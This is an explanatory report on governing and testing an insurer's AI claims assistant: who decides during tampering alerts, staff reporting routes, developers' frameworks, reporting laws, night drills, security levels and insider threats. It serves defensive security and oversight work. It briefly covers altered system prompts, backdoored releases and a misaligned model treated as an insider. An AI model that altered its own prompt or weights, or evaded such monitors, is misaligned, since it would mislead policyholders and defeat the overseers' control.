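Everyone with a decision to make also needs a deputy. Suppose the head of claims is out of reach for 15% of the year, or 1,314 hours. If her deputy is also out of reach for 15% of the year, independently of her, nobody can make her decisions for about 2% of the year, or 197 hours. In practice their absences would overlap more, because both will want time off in the same week in August, so the insurer doesn't let them go away together. It also gives deputies their permissions in advance, so that they can act at 3 a.m. without first requesting access.

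Anyone who proposed, approved or deployed a change shouldn't judge an alert about it. They believe the change was harmless, so they will tend to read the alert as a false alarm. But they know more about the change than anyone else, so the responder should question them and then decide without them.

This conflict is common in small teams. If 12 engineers take equal turns on duty, about one in 12 alerts about engineers' changes will reach the engineer who proposed the change. With three administrators, one in three will reach the administrator who deployed it. The paging software can check the person on duty against the names in the release tool and, if they match, call the next person on the rota.

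| Decision | Who decides | Deputy | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a level 3 or 4 alert; raise any alert | Engineer on duty | Second engineer | Nobody |
| Revoke access, freeze releases or block payment proposals | Engineer on duty | Administrator on duty | Nobody |
| Roll back, or take the assistant offline | Engineer on duty | Administrator on duty | The other person on duty must agree, if they answer within five minutes |
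| Lower a level 1 or 2 case | Engineers' manager, as incident lead | A senior engineer | Anyone senior who raised the level must agree |
| Declare the intruder shut out | Security head | Her deputy | Incident lead advises |
| Put the assistant back into service | Head of claims, as model owner | A claims manager | Security head must agree |
| Tell affected policyholders | Head of claims | A claims manager | Legal officer advises |
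| Report to an authority, or give notice under a contract | Legal officer | Compliance manager | Security head advises |
| Shut down other systems, or make a public statement | Chief operating officer | Finance director | Security head and legal officer advise |

The head of claims and the head of security must both agree to restart the assistant, because their interests differ. Each hour offline costs the head of claims £1,500, at £6 a call, so she may want the assistant back too soon. The head of security doesn't pay for the calls and will get the blame if the intruder returns, so she may keep it offline too long. If they haven't agreed within an hour, the chief operating officer decides.

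### One security chief or a separate safety lead

NSA and its partner agencies recommend that the person accountable for an AI system's cybersecurity also be accountable for the whole organisation's. They offer this as an example of sound governance without giving reasons. One reason is that intruders usually reach an AI system through ordinary laptops, logins and servers. If Binance had had two security chiefs, each might have seen only half of the attackers' route through the company. A single chief can also order new passwords across the company without negotiating with anyone.

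The argument for a separate safety lead is that many failures involve no intruder. Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 came from xAI's own software update. Someone with a security background will naturally ask who got in, and may lose interest after learning that no one did. A safety lead would ask what the assistant had told people and who had acted on it. A security chief also has to protect the rest of the company, and may well rank a chatbot's wrong answers below a threat to the payroll.

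The agencies' advice covers only cybersecurity, so an organisation can follow it and still appoint a safety lead. OpenAI keeps separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, according to its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Dividing incidents between two leads is difficult because nobody knows at first which kind of incident they have. A sudden run of wrong answers about flood cover might come from an intruder, a careless edit or a faulty library, and finding out which could take hours. If each lead has a separate queue, each may send the case to the other.

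The insurer therefore has one queue and one security head, and its head of claims is responsible for harmful answers, whatever their cause. Either head can raise a case's level, and the incident lead can't lower it without the agreement of whoever raised it. A company that trains its own frontier models has a stronger reason to appoint a separate lead, because its models can do serious damage without any intruder, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

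### When an alert implicates a manager

The paging software should remove anyone whose account or machine appears in a case from that case's alerts and page their deputy instead. For example, an engineering manager may also be the incident lead. If a write to the model registry from his computer triggered an alert, he would hear about it within minutes and could lower its severity.

If the security head pressures an engineer to close an awkward case before an audit, the log will show only that the engineer closed it. Staff therefore need a second escalation route that bypasses their managers. At the insurer, they can call the company's auditor or the outside director who chairs the board's audit committee. The auditor already receives the log's latest hash every hour, so he can check whether anyone has rewritten the entries.

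Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lets staff report suspected violations of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate, which makes it harder for managers to bury a report by rejecting it.

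In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These promises don't cover every security alert.

The law requires some protections. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, requires the largest developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report them. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. In the EU, the whistleblower directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Seven days is far too long to wait while an intruder is still active, so the insurer's second route has both a telephone number and a form.

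Anonymity doesn't protect people much in a small team. If somebody reports one administrator's unexplained logins, only two other administrators could have noticed them. The insurer relies more on a rule that the audit committee's chair must approve the dismissal or demotion of anyone who has made a report in the past two years. The rule also covers people whose honest suspicions turned out to be wrong, since otherwise only someone with proof would dare to report.

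A written rule can still fail if managers resent the people who use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, recommends that Meta strengthen its whistleblower protections and "align culture with policy".

### What AI developers publish

The four developers differ widely in how much they publish about who decides. Anthropic gives the most detail about a specific post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives reports, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and reviews major contracts. The chief executive and the officer jointly make the final decision on a risk assessment, so Anthropic has the joint ownership that the insurer avoids. When the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board,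 must also approve the decision.

OpenAI's incident plan for AI safety sets out how staff assess an event's severity and which teams they notify. OpenAI also describes escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations in a company statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The plan assigns legal responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, but doesn't name a post responsible for an incident. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about releasing a model. The company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

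The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added one paragraph on internal governance. It states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions escalation procedures, but specifies no roles or deadlines. An "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a release. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives, and recommended appointing an executive risk officer.

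xAI designates "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for critical incidents. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) doesn't identify them. It does list public comments on X among the sources of alerts, which makes sense for a company whose users spotted Grok's altered prompt in February 2025 before its managers did. The company says it may temporarily shut a system down completely if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk. The word "may" leaves open who would decide.

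| Developer | Accountable post | Who accepts the risk of a release | Published route for staff concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and the officer | Anonymous reports; choice of recipient; a board member if the report is about the officer |
| OpenAI | None for incidents; two legal entities | Leadership, on a safety group's advice | Employee escalation, without details |
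| Google DeepMind | None in its governance section | An unnamed governance function | Escalation procedures, without details |
| xAI | Risk owners, unidentified | Not specified | Employee escalation, without details |

A company may have detailed internal rules that it doesn't publish, so the table is better evidence of how open each company is than of how well it would respond at night. The frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's defines a systemic risk partly by incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. An altered prompt that led to every young driver being underpaid by £200 would fall far below those thresholds, although OpenAI says its incident plan has a broader scope. An organisation in the insurer's position can copy Anthropic's reporting routes and OpenAI's on-call rotations, but it has to write its own rules for ordinary harm.

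### Dividing duties between provider and deployer

The provider has records of who trained, signed and delivered each release, while the insurer has records of who installed it and what the assistant then told policyholders. Investigators may need both. If a new release misbehaves, the insurer can confirm that the files match the signed manifest, but only the provider can find out who used the signing key.

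Neither company should hand over all its logs, because the insurer's logs contain injury reports and the provider's may reveal other customers' business. The contract can list the extracts that each must supply on request. The provider would send release numbers, hashes and signing records, and the insurer would send records of failed checks and examples of bad answers, with personal details removed.

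The contract should also specify what each party has to report without being asked. The provider has to tell the insurer about a stolen signing key, a tampered release, a backdoor discovered later, or a break-in affecting any account that can deliver files. The insurer has to tell the provider if somebody copies the weights, which probably belong to the provider, or if a clean copy of the model gives the same bad answers as the live one. The second finding suggests other customers have the same problem.

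A short notice period is worth bargaining for. Suppose an employee of the provider has tampered with a release that the insurer is already using, and 2% of answers have changed. If the provider waits 72 hours before telling the insurer, another 360 conversations will contain altered answers, compared with 20 if it waits four hours. The period should start when the provider suspects a problem, because confirming one may take weeks.

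Both sides also need a phone number that somebody answers at night. Otherwise a warning may take days to arrive, as one of Anthropic's did in July 2026.

NSA and its partners advise deployers to consider security requirements when they draw up contracts, and to define each party's role and accountability. They also tell deployers to require a threat model from the main developer, which describes how someone might attack or misuse the system. The insurer can use it to decide which events should trigger an alert. The insurer's contract also requires the relevant logs to be stored for a year, lets the insurer refuse updates during a release freeze, holds the provider's contractors to the same notice period, and limits how the provider's staff access the insurer's systems.

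A company that rents a model through the provider's interface depends much more on these contract terms. The provider controls the weights and the serving software and holds the logs for both, so the customer can't revoke an intruder's access to the weights or software, or roll the model back. The contract needs to include advance notice of model changes, a way to request an earlier version, and a record of every login to the customer's account.

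### Which laws require a report

Suppose the insurer, a British company, also sells motor and home policies in Ireland through a subsidiary that uses the same assistant. EU law then applies to that business.

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from a Slovenian regulator,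 gives the same date for the stand-alone systems.

Articles 15 and 26 are among the rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a lawyer should check its start date separately. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little effect before the rules that define them begin to apply.

Other rules depend on how much computation went into training the model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. If the provider trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, it used 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. The provider's model is below these thresholds,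 although the EU can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers above the EU threshold can comply with Article 55. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), the code sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and binds only the companies that sign it.

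| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the insurer report a rewritten prompt that harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | None; high-risk systems must resist tampering | None | None | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | The deployer of a high-risk system identifies a serious incident | Immediately | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | No |
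| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The provider learns of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
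| Code of practice, security chapter | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The same | No |
| NIS2 directive | A significant incident at a company in a listed sector | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month later | National cyber incident team or authority | No, because NIS2 doesn't list insurance |
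| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | A critical safety incident at a frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident at a frontier developer | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |

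Suppose an intruder rewrites the insurer's system prompt, staff restore it within 20 minutes, and nobody is harmed. The AI Act's high-risk rules wouldn't apply even if they were already in force, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance and doesn't mention motor or home claims. If the insurer extended the assistant to pricing life cover, it would probably count as a provider under the Act as well as a deployer, since it built the assistant around a bought model and runs it under its own name. The insurer itself would then have the duty to report under Article 73.

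Under the Act, a serious incident includes a breach of EU duties to protect fundamental rights, as well as serious harm to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure. If someone rewrote a system's prompt so that it rejected claims from people with foreign names, that might qualify even though nobody was injured.

SB 53 doesn't apply to this case, for several reasons. The insurer isn't a frontier developer. The law's tampering clause covers only unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights, and only if death or bodily injury results. Even a frontier developer would have nothing to report under that clause if an intruder rewrote its prompt. Delaney and colleagues describe the RAISE Act's text as substantially identical to SB 53's, but New York's deadline is shorter. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it as 72 hours when she signed the act in December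 2025.

A federal law could still override both states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state's statute. Blocking one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, so a developer's lawyers need to keep checking for either.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, has a broader test: a significant incident can be one that only could have caused severe disruption or considerable damage. If an intruder rewrote the prompt of an electricity supplier's assistant so that it gave dangerous advice, the supplier might have to send an early warning even if staff caught the change in time. Each country implements the directive through its own law, and several countries were late in passing theirs.

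Two laws that aren't about AI matter more to the insurer than any in the table. One is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers insurers' computer systems. An insurer must send the financial regulator a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovering it. A malicious break-in to a system that supports a critical service can count as major if it could lead to data loss, even if nobody has found any. The Irish subsidiary may therefore have to report the intrusion because of how the intruder got in, whatever the new prompt contained.

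Data protection law applies in both countries. If the stolen account could open policyholders' conversations, the insurer may have had a personal data breach, which it must report within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so the legal officer should check the current text.

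These periods start when the insurer becomes aware of the incident or, in one case, when it classifies the incident. In the 2:10 a.m. example, the insurer probably became aware with the administrator's phone call at about 2:20. The engineer on duty should record that time and page the legal officer for every level 1 case, because if she first hears about it at a Monday meeting, she may already have missed a deadline. Her first notice can be short, so she only needs to know what happened, when staff noticed and what they have shut off. She can send the cause later.

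## Testing whether the controls work

The insurer's controls may differ from what its documents describe, because staff can configure a system wrongly or stop following a procedure. The insurer therefore hires an outside assessor to test them. For AI systems that are ready to deploy, NSA and its partner agencies recommend outside audits and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. The insurer repeats its tests every year because permissions and habits change.

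The assessor needs records from the live system and should give little weight to policies and managers' assurances. She should choose the samples herself and watch staff retrieve them.

### Five tests

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| List everyone who can write to the live model today | Staff export the list from the live systems within an hour, and it matches the permission table | Staff hand over the permission table itself, or the export includes someone who has left |
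| Trace five recent changes to their approvals | Each has a reason and two approvals of the exact text, both given before deployment | An approval dated after deployment, or a change missing from the release tool |
| Hash a file on a live server | The hash matches the signed manifest in the vault, and the release number is current | A mismatch, or a reference hash stored on the same server |
| Plant a harmless unauthorised change | An alert reaches the engineer on duty within two minutes, and she investigates | No alert, or an engineer who closes it as a probable repair |
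| Run an escalation drill at night | People with the right authority answer in time and contain the problem | Nobody replaces a person who can't be reached |

When reviewing the list of who can alter the model, the assessor asks about every route to it, including database accounts and restored backups. Only three administrators should be able to deploy a change through the release tool, so if the export has seven names, staff have to explain the other four. A guess such as "we think that's an old test account" counts as a failure.

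She picks the five changes from the servers' own logs because the release tool would not show changes that had bypassed it. Five changes are enough to find out whether the insurer keeps usable records, but too few to estimate how often people skip approval. If 20 of the year's 200 changes lacked approval, a random sample of five would miss all of them 59% of the time. She would need to sample 27 changes for a 95% chance of including at least one that lacked approval. She should also ask for one emergency change and one direct repair, where staff are more likely to have skipped required steps.

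The hash check takes less than three seconds for a 5 GB weight file at 2 GB a second. The assessor also has staff alter one byte of the copy on a spare server and restart the server. It should fetch a clean copy instead of loading the altered one.

The planted change could be a blank line at the end of the system prompt. Even that might affect the model's answers, so the assessor uses a server that the monitoring program checks but that receives no policyholders' conversations that night. She should plant other kinds of changes on other days, such as a moved version label or an unlisted library. If she plants ten changes of one kind and all ten raise alerts, the insurer could still be missing up to 26% of such changes, because a detector with that miss rate would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

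### A drill at 3 a.m.

The insurer combines the planted change with its night drill. The outside tester gets a temporary account that can write only to server 4 and expires at 5 a.m. The company's auditor, the chair of the audit committee and the security head know the date, and the security head can stop the drill. Nobody tells the people on duty, because staff who expect a drill will keep their phones beside them.

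| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | The tester adds a blank line to the system prompt on server 4 |
| 3:01 | The monitoring program finds the mismatch and pages the engineer and the administrator on duty |
| 3:09 | The engineer acknowledges the alert |
| 3:12 | She finds no approved change, revokes the tester's account and freezes releases |
| 3:14 | She phones the administrator, who doesn't answer |
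| 3:17 | She phones the engineers' manager, who takes over as incident lead |
| 3:19 | The administrator's five minutes run out, so the engineer may roll back alone |
| 3:21 | She restores the approved prompt, and its hash matches |
| 3:24 | The manager raises the case to level 1 and pages the head of claims and the legal officer |
| 3:28 | The head of claims answers |
| 3:50 | The legal officer still hasn't answered, so the manager phones her deputy, the compliance manager, who does |
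| 4:40 | The compliance manager finishes a draft notice to the regulator, and the auditor ends the drill without sending it |

The engineer met her 15-minute deadline and used her authority correctly, but the drill exposed two faults that a paper review would probably have missed. The paging software stopped calling as soon as she acknowledged the alert, so it never tried another administrator. It should require a separate answer from each person it pages. The legal officer had also changed her phone number without updating the rota, which caused a 26-minute delay.

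If the change had been real and had affected all four servers, about 88 conversations would have used the altered prompt by 3:21. The insurer should also run a drill in which nobody answers, to check that the shutdown program takes the assistant offline after 20 minutes. At £6 a call, a ten-minute outage would cost about £250.

With four drills a year and twelve engineers, each engineer will face one about every three years. The insurer can give engineers who aren't drilled that year practice in the daytime by handing them an invented alert and asking them to log in, find the rollback and phone the next person on the rota.

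### Times and counts

The drill gives the insurer four intervals to track. Time to detect, from the change to the alert, was 1 minute. Time to acknowledge, from the alert to a person's response, was 8 minutes. Time to contain, from the alert until no altered answer could reach a user, was 20 minutes. Time to notify runs from when staff become aware of an incident until they tell the people or authorities concerned. In the drill, the notice was ready 76 minutes after the case reached level 1.

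A short average time to detect can mean that the insurer isn't finding the slow cases. Suppose it finds nine alterations within an hour each and then, after a better search of its logs, a tenth that is 90 days old. The mean rises from one hour to nine days, although detection has improved. The median is still one hour and doesn't reflect the old case. Reporting the median and the longest time together is safer, as is never tying a manager's bonus to either.

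Some published figures combine the time taken to detect a breach with the time taken to contain it. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) gives an average of 241 days to identify and contain a data breach, including the time to restore services. A company that took 240 days to notice a breach and one day to respond would have the same figure as one that noticed on the first day and took 240 days to recover, though the two would need to fix very different problems.

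An engineer can acknowledge an alert without acting on it, so the insurer should also record when she takes her first useful action, which in the drill was 11 minutes after the alert. Time to contain can also be understated. If the insurer had stopped the clock when the engineer revoked the account, it would have reported 11 minutes instead of 20, even though the altered prompt was still in place.

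Time to notify, when measured from discovery, leaves out how long a company took to find the problem. Anthropic sent notices in July 2026, days after it discovered the break-ins but months after the earliest one. People outside the company will care more about the longer period, so the insurer should measure from both the event and its discovery.

The insurer also counts the share of changes with full approval. Since its release tool rejects anything without approval, the tool's records will always give 100%. If the servers' logs show 206 changes and the release tool recorded only 200, the true share is 97%. Even if every change was approved, that wouldn't prove that anyone reads the requests. To check that, the assessor can submit a few proposals with an obvious fault, such as a wrong excess, and count how many the claims managers approve. She withdraws the proposals before anyone deploys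 them.

A standing exception is open-ended permission to break a rule, such as letting a supplier's account log in without a hardware key. The number of exceptions is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. If the insurer closes nine trivial exceptions and keeps one that lets an old script overwrite the live weights, the count falls from ten to one but most of the risk remains. Managers can also reduce the count to zero by loosening the rule to allow the same behaviour. A list of each exception's age, owner and permissions is more useful than a total. In 2025, Anthropic still planned to improve the metrics it uses to check that staff resolve exceptions on time.

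### Security levels matched to attackers

The insurer could pass every test and still lose its model to a foreign intelligence agency. An assessor therefore needs to say which attackers the controls should stop. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights.

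| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware keys for sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people; decoys; tests that imitate an insider |
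| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Limits on output speed built into hardware; protection of weights in memory |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

RAND thought SL5 was "currently not possible" in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the two highest. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered these extremely useful and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work, so the simple arithmetic in favour of such limits doesn't settle whether to use them.

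RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme, so the assessor shouldn't issue an "SL3 certificate", but she can still use the levels to spot gaps. The insurer has several SL3 measures, including decoys and two-person control, but it falls short of SL2 if it hasn't encrypted its staff's laptops. Measures against insiders matter more to the insurer than the level number. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and names them as one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

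The levels cover only theft, copying and imitation of the weights. RAND acknowledges that a model's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it, is also important, but excludes it from the scheme. Some of the measures help against both theft and alteration. Requiring a colleague's approval to open the weights makes it harder for an insider to copy or change them, and SL3 includes frequent comparisons with a known good configuration. But limiting outgoing data doesn't prevent alteration. SecurityWeek gives the example of an attacker who disrupts a factory by manipulating its model's weights without stealing them. The levels also leave out the system prompt, which isn't part of the weights.

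A later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), fills part of this gap at the top level. It is meant to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality at AI laboratories facing an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights would run only signed and tested code, on a network with no outside connections. Two people would have to authorise any critical operation. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

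The draft is only version 0.1. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. It treats a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as a kind of insider, but doesn't yet include measures specific to it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, extends RAND's scheme by proposing five levels for protecting the know-how behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. It too concerns disclosure, so it doesn't help the insurer with an altered prompt.

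Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, which it activated in May 2025, covers fewer attackers than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, basic insiders and broad, untargeted state campaigns from stealing its weights. It left out state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, insiders working for a state, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It also left out "sophisticated insiders" with access to the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders in February 2026. The insurer's three administrators would all be sophisticated insiders by Anthropic's definition, so an assessor who copied Anthropic's list of attackers would not test the controls against the people best placed to alter the assistant.

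### What surveys of breached organisations can show

IBM's annual survey of data breaches has covered AI access controls since 2025. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the survey, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and analyses it.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations in the sample | 600 | 602 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
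| Share reporting a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | More than 20% |
| Share of those without proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |

The 2026 figures come from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) and its press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The sample covers 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

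The survey sampled only organisations that had suffered a data breach, so its finding that over a fifth had their AI attacked doesn't apply to organisations in general. In 2025, another 8% didn't know whether their AI had been attacked. The rise from 13% to over 20% could come from more attacks, wider use of AI or better detection. IBM also counts attacks that extract training data or plant instructions in a prompt, so its figures don't show how often anyone altered a deployed model.

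To show whether access controls work, the 92% needs to be compared with the figure for organisations that had no AI breach. The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison, because only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. If exactly 20% of the sample had an AI breach, 18.4% were breached without proper controls and 1.6% were breached despite having them. Dividing by the 60% without controls and the 40% with them gives AI breach rates of about 31% and 4%.

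That is a large difference, but the second rate is based on only about ten organisations. The calculation also assumes that "access controls" and "proper AI access controls" mean the same thing. A manager whose AI system has just been breached may be more likely to call its controls improper, and companies with good access controls probably have other good habits too. The survey is consistent with the idea that access controls prevent many breaches, but it doesn't prove it.

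Most of the reported causes are familiar. Compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins caused 27% of the AI breaches, and misconfigured cloud services caused another 27%. An assessor with two days should therefore spend much of her time on the software around the model.

### Audits, certificates and staffing

By May 2025, Anthropic had passed audits for four widely used schemes: ISO 27001 for information security management, ISO 42001 for AI management, CSA STAR Level 2 for cloud security, and SOC 2 Type 2, which provides an auditor's opinion on how well controls worked over a past period. Anthropic's own standard also requires a sampling-based audit of whether its controls work, independent checks of its list of threats, and regular tests by expert attackers. Outside auditors had already suggested what Anthropic called important improvements to the design of its controls.

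These audits are better evidence than a company's description of itself, but a certificate doesn't show who currently has write access. Auditors look at samples, and the certificate may cover only some of the company's systems. If the insurer's provider sends an ISO 27001 certificate, the insurer should ask which systems it covers and whether they include the one that signs model releases. The insurer should also ask for the SOC 2 report itself, because it lists any tests that the controls failed.

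There is no settled audit specifically for AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance. Specifications for high-level attack tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and playbooks for responding to incidents ranked third. Three of the paper's twelve authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, the testing company involved in Anthropic's July incidents, and the paper discloses that Irregular sells such tests and audits. RAND had independent reviewers check whether that interest had influenced the recommendations. Because the insurer has no standard test to buy, its assessor has to assemble her own.

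Staffing figures are hard to interpret, though they are easy to compare. Anthropic expected its standard to require 5–10% of employees to work on security, and reported 5.2% in May 2025, just above the bottom of that range. The figure includes "security-adjacent" roles, so a company could raise it by relabelling jobs. It also measures effort rather than results. Five per cent of the 15 engineers and administrators on the insurer's assistant would be three-quarters of one person, which isn't enough to answer alerts every night, however skilled that person is.

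### Confidential reports on insider threats

Outsiders usually learn very little about how a developer guards against its own staff. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed that developers of frontier models give regulators this information in a confidential annex, separate from their reports on AI misbehaviour. The annex would accompany quarterly reports on the risks of models that developers use internally. If something undermined a developer's case that a model was safe to use, the developer would send an update within 14 days.

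The annex would list roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, such as using a model, training it further or opening its weights. It would also cover background checks, monitoring, breaches of security rules, the number of people flagged as possible risks, and tests that imitate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service. Developers would have to include the strongest arguments against their conclusions and explain anything they left out.

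Laws in California and New York require developers to report on risks from internal use but let them decide much of what the reports contain. The proposal by Delaney and colleagues asks for more, but it would not treat an updated system prompt as enough, by itself, to require a new assessment. That is sensible for routine edits, which would otherwise flood the regulator, but it leaves a gap for unauthorised edits, which would need to be handled separately as security incidents.

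They want secrecy because a malicious employee could use a description of the vetting and monitoring to evade both. This is a good reason to hide some details, such as which of the insurer's passwords are decoys.

But a company can also use secrecy to hide a weak control. If a developer's report is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether three people have write access or three hundred. After CodeWall's claims about McKinsey's chatbot, outsiders had two statements that seemed to conflict and no way to check either. Delaney and colleagues recognise that a report is useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess it. A regulator with only a few specialists may file the annex without questioning it.

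Developers could publish results while keeping their methods confidential. The insurer, for example, could publish its median and longest drill times, the share of changes with full approval, and the assessor's name and the scope of the assessment. It could give the number of people with write access as a range, so that an intruder wouldn't learn that there were only three people to bribe. It would share the alarm thresholds, the rota and the locations of decoys only with the assessor, the auditor and the regulator.

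Published results would still come from the company, so someone independent has to be able to check them. A regulator could choose the five changes or the night of the drill, and send its own specialist to plant the blank line. The company then couldn't pass just by writing a good report. These checks would take a few days of work a year and reveal almost nothing to an intruder.
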